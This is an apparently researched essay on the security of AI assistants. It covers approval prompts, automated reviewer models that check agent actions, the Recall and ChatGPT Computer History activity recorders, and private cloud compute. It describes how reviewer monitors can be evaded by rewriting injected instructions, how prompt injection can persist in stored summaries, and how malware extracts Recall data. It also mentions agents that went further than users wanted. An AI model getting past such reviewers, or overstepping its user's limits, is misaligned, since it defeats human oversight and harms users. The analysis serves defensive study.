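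Requests from agents are more like the certificate warnings. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 999 requests in 1,000 were fine, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. To distinguish users who read every command from those who approve every prompt automatically, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests people approved.

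Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), has better evidence of how habits change. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That may work for programmers, who can read the commands and usually have earlier versions of their files, but it's a poor guide to what would work for someone whose assistant is answering mail.

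During tests of macOS Sequoia in 2024, Apple asked users every week whether a screen-recording application could keep its access. iphonewalle's *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reports that people quickly tired of this, so Apple made the prompt monthly before release and then reduced it further for applications in regular use. The first test version of macOS 26 added warnings about programs running in the background, including firewalls, which are meant to run there. *Even more warning dialogs*, from heise online, reports that testers found these irritating too.

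Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the user catches 80% of the harmful ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. On average, approval would reduce harmful actions from one every 20 days to one every 100 days.

- In a year the user sees 50 × 365 = 18,250 requests.
- About 18 of them are harmful.
- The user misses 20% of those, so 18.25 × 0.2 ≈ 3.7 harmful actions go ahead.

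An 80% catch rate is a generous assumption for someone who sees one harmful request every 20 days on average, among about 1,000 harmless ones. At 50%, the user would approve about nine harmful requests a year. The calculation counts a message sent to the wrong person the same as an emptied bank account. It also assumes that the request describes the action accurately. In Yair's attack on Gemini, the user said yes to one question and Gemini treated the answer as consent to a different one, so reading the question carefully would not have revealed the attack.

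### Permission from the user's own gesture

The system can avoid the extra question by inferring permission from something the user was going to do anyway. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) develops this idea. An application that needs the camera includes a camera button that the operating system draws and controls. When the user presses it, the system gives the application access to the camera for that purpose. The application can't press the button itself or disguise it as something else, so the press is good evidence of what the user wants.

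Macs already treat some user actions as permission. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes consent, where macOS asks the user for permission, from intent, where the user's action grants it, such as opening a document through the system's file window. In macOS Sonoma, Apple added a system window that lets people choose what to share in a video call, so the video-call application doesn't need permission to record the entire screen (Tsai, 2023). Apple offers a similar list for card payments, which lets someone share business lunches with an expenses application and keep personal shopping private.

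This works very well for small jobs. If a user drags a contract onto the assistant and asks for a summary, the assistant needs only that contract. But people want assistants so that they don't have to find the files themselves. The request "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" doesn't identify the booking email, the passport scan or the calendar, and if the user had to select each one, they would still be doing most of the work.

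Agents that operate the screen create another problem because they can make gestures themselves. If Gemini can move the pointer, it might click the camera button, and the system would treat the click as the user's own. An operating system can refuse simulated clicks on its own controls if it can reliably tell them from real ones. The agent then has to wait for a person to click, so the control works like another approval prompt.

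### Asking less often

Another approach is to ask for approval only before irreversible actions, such as sending a message, paying or permanently deleting a file. If the assistant adds the wrong dish to an online basket, the user can remove it before paying. People should also read the questions more carefully if there are fewer of them.

It is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Loading a web page looks harmless, but it can send stolen text out in its address, and nobody can retrieve that text afterwards. A bad edit may also be reversible only for a short time, because, according to Cross, Gemini's backups of the files it works on expire within 24 hours or when the user gives it a new prompt.

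The benefit therefore depends heavily on which actions no longer trigger a question. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the system cuts the 50 daily questions to five, that those five include 90% of the harmful requests, and that the user now catches 95% of the harmful requests they see. About 1.8 harmful actions a year go ahead without a question and another 0.8 with the user's approval. The total falls from 3.7 to 2.6 and the user answers a tenth as many questions, but most of the remaining harm comes from actions the user never saw.

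Containment can also reduce the number of permission prompts, since an agent doesn't need to ask about actions that can't affect anything outside its sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. This is probably the least controversial way to reduce prompts, but it helps less with mail or shopping, where useful actions have effects outside the sandbox.

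Time limits deal with permissions that people have forgotten or never knowingly gave. Six Colors (2024) describes an abuser who installs a monitoring application on a partner's computer and grants it every permission. If the permission expires, the system has to ask again, and the partner may notice. A new request could also alert someone whom a scammer has guided through the settings. Yet Apple's experience with screen recording suggests that people soon resent renewing a permission they meant to give. Time limits also don't prevent quick thefts, because an agent can forward a sign-in code seconds after the user grants access. For an agent, ending a permission when the task is done would make more sense than ending it after a month, and it would avoid the problem with Gemini's "Always allow".

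### Letting software review the agent

The last alternative is to have a machine review the agent's actions, since it doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model examines proposed actions and blocks the ones it judges unsafe. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from this model so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can easily influence its decisions. Google has added a second model to Chrome to check Gemini's actions, and offers researchers up to $20,000 for getting past its new defences, as Bonggolto reports in *Google’s new model stops Gemini from going rogue in Chrome*. For developers who build their own agents, Google's *Computer use* describes an optional scan of each screenshot for hidden instructions. Google also tells these developers to ask the user when its safety check requires confirmation, according to guidance quoted in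 Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini can now control your computer*.

Anthropic reported that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In the illustration, a reviewer with these error rates would not ask the user any questions. It would let through about 3.1 harmful actions a year, slightly fewer than a user who catches 80% of them would, and block about 73 harmless ones.

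The reviewer could also pass its doubtful cases to the user instead of blocking them. The user would then get about 88 questions a year, or fewer than two a week, and roughly 15 of the 88 would be about harmful actions. That gives the user a good reason to read each one. This looks like the most promising arrangement, though the 3.1 harmful actions that the reviewer missed would still go ahead.

The estimate is least reliable for deliberate attacks. Anthropic's 52 cases involved overeager agents, which misjudge their task but don't try to fool the reviewer. An attacker can keep rewriting a hostile instruction until it gets past both models, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did against other defences. If the reviewer and the agent come from the same company, they may also share blind spots. Withholding web pages and emails from the reviewer protects it but also removes context, so it may not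 be able to tell the plumber's request for a reply from a thief's.

### A study that could settle the question

None of this evidence measures how often ordinary users approve harmful requests from an assistant they have used for months. Finding out would take a long field experiment on people's own computers. Researchers could randomly assign 1,000 volunteers to five groups: approval of every consequential action, approval of irreversible actions only, permissions that end with each task, access granted through gestures, and an automated reviewer that refers doubtful cases to the volunteer. The assistant would occasionally propose something harmful, such as sending a private file to a stranger, and the system would secretly block it if the volunteer or the reviewer let it through.

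The harmful requests would have to be rare, because people who expect a test every hour stay alert. At the illustrative rate of one in 1,000, each volunteer's assistant would make about nine harmful requests in six months, for a total of roughly 1,800 per group. That is enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%. The researchers would also need to count the harmless actions people refused and the tasks they gave up on, and to compare the first month with the sixth. Some of the harmful requests should come from attackers who know how each system works.

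If people in the first group still caught nearly everything after six months, Apple and Google could reasonably rely on approval prompts. If their catch rate fell sharply while the reviewer's held up against the attackers, it would be better to ask people far less often. Platform owners could run most of this experiment themselves because they control both the prompts and the assistants.

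## Whether a stored record of the user's activity can be protected

Approval prompts can help only when an agent is about to act. A thief can copy a record of the user's past activity without using the agent, so no prompt appears.

Assistants use a stored record of the user's activity because without one they have little information about the user's work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the reviewer complains of having to explain the same background to a coding agent in every new conversation. With a record, the user can ask for "the planning document I was working on yesterday", an example from OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. An assistant can also turn a recorded task into an automation.

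Recording a user's activity creates a risk even if no agent ever acts on the record. A bank's website signs the user out after a few minutes, a password manager locks itself, and a messenger deletes messages on a timer. A recorder copies what these applications display into one store where none of those protections apply, so a deleted message can remain there.

### The first version of Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June, according to Kali Linux Tutorials' *TotalRecall*. Recall took a snapshot of the screen every five seconds. Brinkmann (2024), in *TotalRecall*, reported that it was on by default and that users could turn it off only after setting up the PC. Software on the PC extracted the text from each snapshot and saved it in a database that the user could search.

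Recall's data stayed on the PC, but other programs there could read it. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, released a free tool called TotalRecall that copied and displayed everything Recall had saved. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he said in *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*. Malware running as the user could do the same without special privileges.

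Willison (2024) quotes another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, who ran an ordinary infostealer (malware that collects valuable data and sends it to a criminal) as a test. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had already stolen the Recall data.

Malware running as the user could already take screenshots. Recall mainly added access to activity from before the infection. At one snapshot every five seconds, malware that ran for ten minutes could take 120 screenshots itself. A Recall store covering 30 eight-hour days would hold 172,800 snapshots, or 5,760 a day. A brief infection could therefore expose a month of activity, including messages and web pages that no longer existed anywhere else on the PC.

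Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024.

### How the redesign works

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a new design in September. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and users could remove it from Windows. It would run only on Copilot+ PCs, a class of newer machines with certain security hardware.

Recall's design relies on a virtualization-based enclave, an area of memory that the hypervisor keeps separate from the rest of Windows. Even an administrator or the Windows kernel can't read what is inside. The keys depend on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that protects keys from ordinary software.

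1. The user turns Recall on and registers a face or fingerprint with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system.
2. A background program called the Snapshot Service saves snapshots. Recall encrypts each one with its own key, and also encrypts the index that makes them searchable.
3. The enclave protects those keys. A key derived from the TPM seals them, and they are tied to the user's Windows Hello identity. If the PC didn't start up securely, it can't release them.
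4. When the user opens Recall, Windows Hello checks who is there. A PIN works as a fallback.
5. Code in the enclave runs the search, decrypts the matching snapshots and returns only those results.
6. The results leave the enclave so that Recall can show them on the screen. After a while the authorisation expires, and the user has to sign in again.

This is a large improvement. Someone who steals the laptop, or has another account on it, gets only encrypted data. While the store is locked, the secrecy of the snapshots already in it no longer depends on trusting the Windows kernel, which is better protection than ordinary files receive. A compromised kernel could presumably still capture the screen as the user worked.

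The weak point is step 6, because a picture must be decrypted before a person can view it. Microsoft tried to limit the exposure by making the Snapshot Service a protected process, which Windows shields from other programs as it does antivirus software. It also limited the rate of queries to the enclave. But the program that draws Recall's window runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft's design treats it as untrusted.

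### What the filter misses

Recall also has a filter, on by default, that is meant to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the store. Microsoft claims only that the filter "helps reduce" how much of this information Recall saves.

Tests found that Recall's filter misses some sensitive data. gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024) described a December test of a preview version, in which Recall saved card numbers that the tester typed into custom web forms but blocked them on two online shops. Chipp.in reported another test in which Recall skipped most of the screens it should have, though the tester got it to save some sensitive data with a little trickery. Microsoft may have improved the filter since.

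Sensitive pages that the filter misses accumulate in the store. If someone views 20 sensitive pages a day and the filter catches 95% of them, one page a day gets through on average, so a 30-day store holds about 30. The misses probably wouldn't be spread evenly. If the filter fails to recognise a form that a payroll clerk uses, Recall could save every card or ID number the clerk enters there.

Even a filter that caught every card number would leave most private information in the store, because information such as a diagnosis has no recognisable format. Users can exclude particular applications and websites, and some applications, such as Signal, block Recall themselves (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). The security of whatever is still recorded depends on who can open the store.

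### Malware that waits for the user to sign in

Microsoft released the redesigned Recall in April 2025. Less than a year later, Hagenah returned with a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he attacked AIXHost.exe, the program that draws Recall's timeline. It had no sandbox, didn't check what code it loaded, and had no protection against other programs that the same user was running. He called the enclave "rock solid" and didn't attack the encryption, which he considered sound.

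The attack starts with malware that runs as the signed-in user, without administrator rights. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that the malware can wait for the user to open Recall or bring up a real Windows Hello prompt. Once the user has authenticated, the malware inserts code into AIXHost.exe and requests data through Recall's normal interfaces. The enclave decrypts the snapshots and returns them, and the malware copies the pictures, the extracted text and details such as times.

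AIXHost.exe is a confused deputy here, because it is authorized to request the snapshots and the malware uses that authorization. The sign-in doesn't help much, because the user agrees to open Recall and can't see that another program is receiving the results. An unexpected prompt might make a careful user suspicious, but malware can avoid triggering one by waiting for the user to open Recall.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and included his source code. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, replying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". The reasoning, according to Tech Brew, is that Windows deliberately lets one program interact with another, and antivirus software depends on this.

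The reply is consistent with Microsoft's long-standing view that a program running as the user has the user's powers, but it is harder to reconcile with how Microsoft presented the redesign. In the 2024 post, Microsoft promised that the expiring sign-in would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with the user's authentication. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Hagenah as saying that his tool creates exactly that situation. Even if "restrict" doesn't mean "prevent", the restriction doesn't seem to have achieved much, since iTnews reports that the tool could extract the full contents of the database.

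Hagenah also found that a program could delete the Recall data without any authentication, which might destroy evidence after a break-in. He could extract screenshots and some metadata without Windows Hello, though iTnews doesn't say how many. Voss, a blogger who examined the tool, writes that it works only after the user has signed in, so the sign-in probably still protects most of the stored data. Even so, the finding contradicts Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates. iTnews lists these findings separately from the report that Microsoft closed, so Microsoft's reply may not cover them.

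GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall* adds that Hagenah has reported further flaws that he won't describe until Microsoft fixes them. It also reports that criminals have already written code to copy Recall's screenshots from memory and send them to a remote server.

Microsoft could probably make the attack much harder without changing how Windows works in general. It already shields the Snapshot Service from other programs, and it could try to shield the timeline program in the same way. Even then, malware could take screenshots while the user scrolled through Recall, but it would get only what the user looked at.

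### ChatGPT's Computer History

OpenAI announced a similar recorder for the Mac, Computer History, on 13 August 2026. It is part of the ChatGPT application and replaces Chronicle, an earlier experiment that relied on screenshots. Computer History is off by default, requires a Pro, Business or Enterprise subscription, and isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*.

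Computer History uses the Mac's accessibility interface to log clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between applications and text on the screen. It doesn't take pictures, record sound or read passwords that appear as dots, and OpenAI says it never includes private browsing. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* reports that forensic researchers counted about 3,500 logged events in two hours of normal use.

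The events then go through several stages:

1. ChatGPT keeps the raw events on the Mac for up to 48 hours, in a container that other applications can't open without permission.
2. It regularly sends them to OpenAI's servers, where a model summarises them. OpenAI says it doesn't keep the events afterwards, unless the law requires it, or train on them.
3. ChatGPT saves each summary on the Mac as a plain text file, which stays there until the user deletes it.
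4. When a later question calls for one of these summaries, ChatGPT sends it to OpenAI as part of the conversation. According to Kaspersky, OpenAI then stores it under the same rules as any other chat.

The MacStories reviewer opened one of the files. It covered ten minutes of work in just under 700 words and included the article he was writing, the screenshot he had queued for upload and the name of a colleague he had messaged. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce more than 30,000 words.

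ChatGPT's record of the user's activity on a Mac is stored in unencrypted files. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes OpenAI's warning that other programs running under the same account may be able to read them. A thief could therefore read a model's plain-English summary of the user's day without inserting code into another program or waiting for a sign-in. Kaspersky thinks the details would be enough to write a convincing fake email from the victim's boss. Kaspersky sells security software for the Mac, but OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges the weakness.

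OpenAI had a similar problem in 2024, when a developer found that its Mac application kept users' chats in plain text outside the sandbox. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) reported that OpenAI issued an update. With Computer History, OpenAI chose plain text knowingly, perhaps so that people and its coding agent, Codex, could easily open the files. The choice is odd because the raw events, which last two days at most, get better protection than the summaries, which can last for years.

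OpenAI also warns that Computer History increases the risk of prompt injection, since ChatGPT might follow malicious instructions on a website the user visits. If the summary preserves such an instruction, it could affect a conversation weeks later, much like the poisoned memory in Varonis's attack on Copilot. A program that can read the files can normally edit them too, so malware might be able to plant a false memory directly.

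### An outside company's recorder and the platform owner's

| | Recall | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Pictures of the screen and the text in them | Clicks, typing, application switches and on-screen text |
| Where the processing happens | On the PC | On OpenAI's servers |
| What lasts | Encrypted snapshots and index | Plain text summaries |
| What a thief needs | Malware on the PC and, for most of the data, a sign-in by the user | A program running under the user's account |
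| Who receives the data by design | Nobody outside the PC | OpenAI |

A platform owner can build a recorder into the lowest layers of the system. Microsoft controls the hypervisor and sets the hardware requirements for Copilot+ PCs, so it could put Recall's keys where the Windows kernel can't reach them. OpenAI can't add an enclave to macOS, and its software sees only what Apple's accessibility interface offers. Apple can narrow that access in an update, as it began to do for agents in November.

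This doesn't excuse storing the summaries in plain text files. They would have been better kept in the container that already protects the raw events, and any Mac developer can encrypt a file. Microsoft had all the advantages of a platform owner in May 2024 and still planned to ship an unencrypted database. Public criticism seems to have mattered more to whether the record was protected than who owned the operating system.

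Microsoft says it receives none of Recall's snapshots, so a Recall user mainly has to worry about thieves and anyone who knows the PIN. A Computer History user has to worry about thieves and also trust OpenAI with a stream of keystrokes.

Neither design gets consent from the other people in a conversation. OpenAI advises users to pause collection while communicating with others unless they have agreed to it. The MacStories reviewer doubts that many people will pause it, even though doing so takes only a click in the menu bar. Recall has a similar pause button, which also relies on the user to click it.

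### Measuring what a thief would gain

No store that a user can read will be completely safe from malware running under that user's account. A more useful standard is whether the store lets malware collect much more information than it could on the same machine without the store.

Outside researchers could measure this for Recall. They would fill the store with a month of realistic activity, then run their own code as the signed-in user for an hour while the user worked normally and opened Recall once. They would count the snapshots that left the machine, excluding any the user had viewed during that hour. Hagenah's results suggest that, on the version he tested, the count could include nearly every snapshot in the store. If researchers with full knowledge of the design tried for several months and got only a handful, Recall would add little to the damage an ordinary infection can do.

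Microsoft would also have to treat any later increase as a flaw and patch it. It says its own specialists and an outside company tested Recall before release, but those reviews evidently didn't lead it to protect the timeline program. A promise to fix such attacks would help users more than another review.

The filter and the deletion rules need separate tests. Microsoft could publish how often the filter misses each kind of sensitive screen, including medical letters and personnel files as well as card numbers. Testers could also send a few hundred disappearing messages and search the store for them after they expired. If they found most of them, the recorder would be defeating a protection the sender had chosen, even if the store were secure against thieves.

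A lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that Recall's stored record is secure, because criminals have had little reason to focus on it. GeekWire reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run the current version of Recall, and not all of their owners will have turned it on. Criminals would have more reason to focus on it if it became popular.

Computer History would fail the theft test today, because a program can read the summaries without any special technique. OpenAI could fix much of this by encrypting the summaries or moving them into the protected container. Researchers could then test the Mac application in the same way as Recall, but they couldn't tell from a Mac whether OpenAI's servers had discarded the keystrokes after summarising them.

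## Whether the company running the model must be trusted

Outsiders can't normally see what happens to a request in a company's data centre. Apple and Google have both built cloud systems meant to give the phone evidence it can check, so the user doesn't have to rely on the company's promise alone.

### Three places to run a model

If the model runs on the user's own device, no company receives the request. Malware or someone who unlocks the device could still read it, but researchers can inspect the hardware and software. The drawback is that the model has to fit in the device's memory. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters, the values set in training, times the bits used to store each one. Apple's largest model reportedly has about 1.2 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.4 terabytes at 16 bits each and 300 gigabytes even at 2 bits. Apple's best on-device model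 runs on iPads and Macs with 12 gigabytes of memory.

An ordinary cloud service can run the largest models, but its servers must decrypt each request first. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, points out that a cloud provider can then read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how requests can be exposed without bad intent. An engineer investigating a fault might switch on logging and save thousands of requests, or copy private data while backing up a failing server. Policies, contracts and laws forbid misuse, but outsiders cannot check whether the company follows them.

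The third option is a cloud whose operator isn't supposed to be able to read the data. It relies on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote machine is running. The user's device checks this evidence before sending any data.

| Where the model runs | Who could read the request | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | Someone who unlocks the device, or malware on it | The passcode and the operating system |
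| In a cloud with attestation | An operator or intruder who defeats the hardware or gets bad software approved | Encryption to checked servers, restricted software and a public log |
| In an ordinary cloud | The operator's staff, or an intruder with their credentials | Company policy, contracts and the law |

### How a request travels through Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. It originally ran only on servers with Apple chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the later checks. Each server then gets a certificate for keys held in its Secure Enclave, a component that protects them from the rest of the machine.

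Apple also takes a measurement of all the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It publishes these measurements in a log and can't remove entries without detection.

1. The phone determines that the job needs a server and prepares a request containing the email.
2. It attaches a single-use token that proves it may use the service. Apple signed the token without seeing its contents, so it can recognise the token as genuine but can't connect it to a person.
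3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, offers a small set of servers. It doesn't know who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. It rejects any server whose measurements don't match a release in the public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it, and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the email, while Apple's servers receive the request without the address.
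6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the email.

Apple tries to enforce the deletion as well as promise it. Each server creates new random keys for its data storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable, and it regularly recycles the memory that handled requests. Administrators have no remote command line or general logging tool, and receive only a fixed set of server performance measurements.

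The model still needs the plain text, so this isn't end-to-end encryption. Apple assumes that a very capable attacker might break into a server, and tries to prevent that attacker from choosing a victim. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 servers, ten of them can open each request, and an attacker controls one. The attacker could open at most one request in 1,000, or about seven a year from someone who makes 20 a day. The attacker couldn't target that person's requests, though an email in an opened request would often name the people involved.

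The log is most useful against deliberate betrayal. If a government ordered Apple to run software that copied requests, phones would not use it unless Apple listed it in the public log. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new entry, so the spying could go on for a while before outsiders could examine the code, but the entry would remain as evidence.

### What outsiders have found

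Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the materials Apple opened to researchers in October 2024. Researchers can download the server software, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac and read the source code of some important parts. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the client software and experimented with the live service. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol, and found that answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. This is what Apple promises, but it's weak evidence that requests are deleted, because a server could store them without using them in later answers.

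The live service didn't always match Apple's description. It accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times, and it skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. A server could also link requests from the same device, so in the example above, the attacker could tell that the seven requests belonged together. None of this exposed the contents of requests to outsiders. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

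These findings are hard to investigate further because Apple publishes only part of the source code, and researchers can't compile that code to reproduce the exact software on the servers. They have to work largely from compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

Another researcher found a gap in the attestation. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that a startup program on the server didn't properly check the file names inside an archive, so a crafted archive could put a file where it didn't belong. The researcher used one to send the server's logs to another computer. The logs included which application had made a request and how long the prompt was. The attestation covered the approved software but not the extra file, so an altered server looked identical to a clean one.

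The researcher tested the attack only in Apple's virtual environment. An attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Apple fixed the problem and paid $150,000. The case supports Apple's policy of publishing the software, since an outsider found the flaw by examining it. It also shows that a phone can verify which programs a server is running without detecting a setting that changes how they behave.

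Apple also commissions quarterly audits of how it prepares and protects the servers. The April 2026 audit came before the service expanded to Google's data centres. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

### What the user still has to trust

An attestation depends on a secret key inside a chip, and the user has to take the manufacturer's word that the chip is genuine and keeps the key secret. If someone extracted the key, an ordinary computer might be able to pass as an approved server. Apple's inspections make this harder, but the user can't repeat them.

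The user also depends on Apple's signing keys and on the log. Someone who stole a signing key would still have to get the malicious software into the log before phones would accept it. The log is useful only if people watch it and everyone sees the same version. If Apple could show one copy to a targeted phone and another to researchers, the phone might accept software that the researchers never saw. Apple provides tools for checking the log's consistency, but someone independent of Apple has to keep using them.

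The code on the phone is the hardest part to avoid trusting, because it checks the attestations and decides whether to use PCC at all. Dittmar and colleagues found that it makes this decision without telling the user, and that no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. In their tests, proofreading stayed on the device, while summarising a text or drafting a "smart reply" to an email used PCC. The tests came before Siri AI, so different tasks may use PCC now.

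PCC can't protect a request that the phone sends somewhere else. Magid found a failure of this kind in a 2025 test, in which Siri sent the text of WhatsApp messages to other Apple servers. A user can export a report of the phone's PCC requests, but only after the data has left the phone.

PCC greatly reduces the need to trust the people who run Apple's servers, but users must still trust Apple itself, which writes the phone's software, signs the server's software and designs the chips in its original PCC servers. For someone who already relies on an iPhone to protect their messages, this requires fairly little additional trust.

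### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. The Hacker News (2025) lists protections much like Apple's, including encrypted memory, relays run by other companies and anonymous tokens. The platform that runs the models also has no remote command line.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review it. According to NCC Group (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project between April and September. The work included 20 days on attestation and encryption, and 44 on the relay, the log system, the limits on outgoing connections and the front-end server's source code. Another 15 went into the public report.

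NCC Group found that timing differences in the relay could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from the system's many simultaneous users would obscure the pattern. That is plausible for a busy service, but the protection depends partly on the volume of traffic.

The review was substantial, but it covered only selected parts of the system at one point in time. Google can change the software afterwards, and a user can't repeat the consultants' work. Google calls the audit a "foundational step" and promises ways for outsiders to verify more in future. On the available evidence, Apple's original PCC is more open to outside verification because any researcher can download its software without an invitation.

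Private AI Compute also doesn't cover everything that Google calls Gemini. EFF found that Google keeps many Gemini conversations by default, which it couldn't do if the system handling them hid requests from Google. Users therefore can't tell from the name Gemini which protections apply.

### Apple's models on Google's machines

Siri AI complicates Apple's account because Google helped build its models and hosts some of them. Apple's main announcement of Siri AI didn't mention Google, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post Apple published the same day in June 2026, confirmed that Apple had used the technologies behind Gemini to build its new models. It also confirmed that the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents, would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

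The other companies have since confirmed their parts. NVIDIA identifies the chips as its Blackwell processors, and *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's contribution. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple also still runs PCC on its own chips, and nobody has disclosed the financial terms or the Google Cloud regions involved.

The size and price of the largest model are less certain, because both figures come from press reports. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) describes Siri's model as a custom version of Gemini, but Apple's own wording is looser and would also fit a model that Apple trained with a good deal of help from Google.

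| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple built its new models with technologies behind Gemini | Confirmed by Apple and NVIDIA |
| Some requests run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Confirmed by Apple, Google and NVIDIA |
| The largest model has about 1.2 trillion parameters | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year | Reported by Bloomberg |
| The contract bars Google from training on Apple users' data | Attributed to Apple by The Next Web |

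A company can supply a model without receiving the data it processes. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. If Google gives Apple a copy, Apple can run it on its own servers, and using it sends nothing back to Google. The software around the model determines where requests and answers go. When someone sends a question to ChatGPT, however, OpenAI supplies the model and also receives the text.

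A supplier can affect users without seeing their data. If Google's training made a model unusually easy to fool with hostile emails, Apple's version might inherit the weakness. Apple could retrain and test the model, but it couldn't reliably find every such weakness by reading the weights.

Google's role as host is more sensitive because the machines that decrypt the requests are in its buildings. Apple says it keeps complete control of the PCC software there, and that its devices accept only software it has approved. Intel processors and Nvidia chips isolate the work from the rest of Google's system, and a Google security chip called Titan helps verify that a machine started correctly.

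Apple has added protections of its own:

- It keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the PCC fleet.
- For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers.
- The keys sit in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

With the second protection, one manufacturer's stolen key shouldn't be enough to create a convincing fake server. The protection helps much less against a flaw that leaks data from a genuine chip, since the server would still pass both checks. An iPhone owner whose request goes to Google Cloud therefore depends on hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google, as well as on Apple. Apple says it doesn't rely on the chips alone and also opens the surrounding software to inspection. Google and Apple have developed open-source software for the layer that manages these machines.

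### What Apple has opened since June

In June, Apple promised to publish all the software for PCC on Google Cloud, provide research tools and let selected researchers use live servers in a special mode. It also promised an updated security guide later in the year. The service began as a preview, and Apple wrote that it would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set of protections over the summer. Apple didn't specify which protections were missing at first.

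Few published sources cover what happened next. In July, InfoQ still described the updated guide as something Apple planned to publish. On 7 July, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a new contents list for the guide. The list included several new pages about agents, but no entry mentioned Google Cloud by name. In mid-September, the newest post about PCC on Apple's security research blog was still the June announcement. It is unclear whether Apple kept its promises later in the autumn.

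One new entry in the guide is important for Siri because it describes an agent that handles conversations over a lasting connection, with "bounded cross-request state". This apparently means that the server keeps some data between requests. An assistant needs that data to understand a follow-up question, but keeping it complicates the promise that data disappears once the answer has been sent. Researchers would need to know what the server keeps, for how long, and what happens if the connection breaks.

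Siri also keeps a conversation history outside PCC. Apple's new Siri application synchronises past conversations between a user's devices through iCloud, so they remain even after a PCC server deletes the request.

Scientific American wrote in June that the privacy of the combined system rested largely on Apple's word until Apple opened it to inspection, which was a fair judgement at the time. Apple has given researchers much more to examine about its own servers than about Google's, so evidence for the original PCC shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the new one.

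### Microsoft's plan to mix local and cloud models

Microsoft is preparing to divide work between the PC and the cloud. In October, Millward reported in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (2026) that Copilot would gain features combining local data, local models and cloud services "in the coming months".

New hardware can run more capable models locally. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, which starts at $2,599, can be configured with 128 gigabytes of memory and run models with more than 120 billion parameters. Microsoft also plans to support DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. At 3 bits per parameter, that model would take up about 107 gigabytes. Microsoft says this class of PC offers the previous year's leading capabilities. The best models still don't fit on a laptop, as Whittaker objects, but that matters less for everyday jobs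 such as summarising mail.

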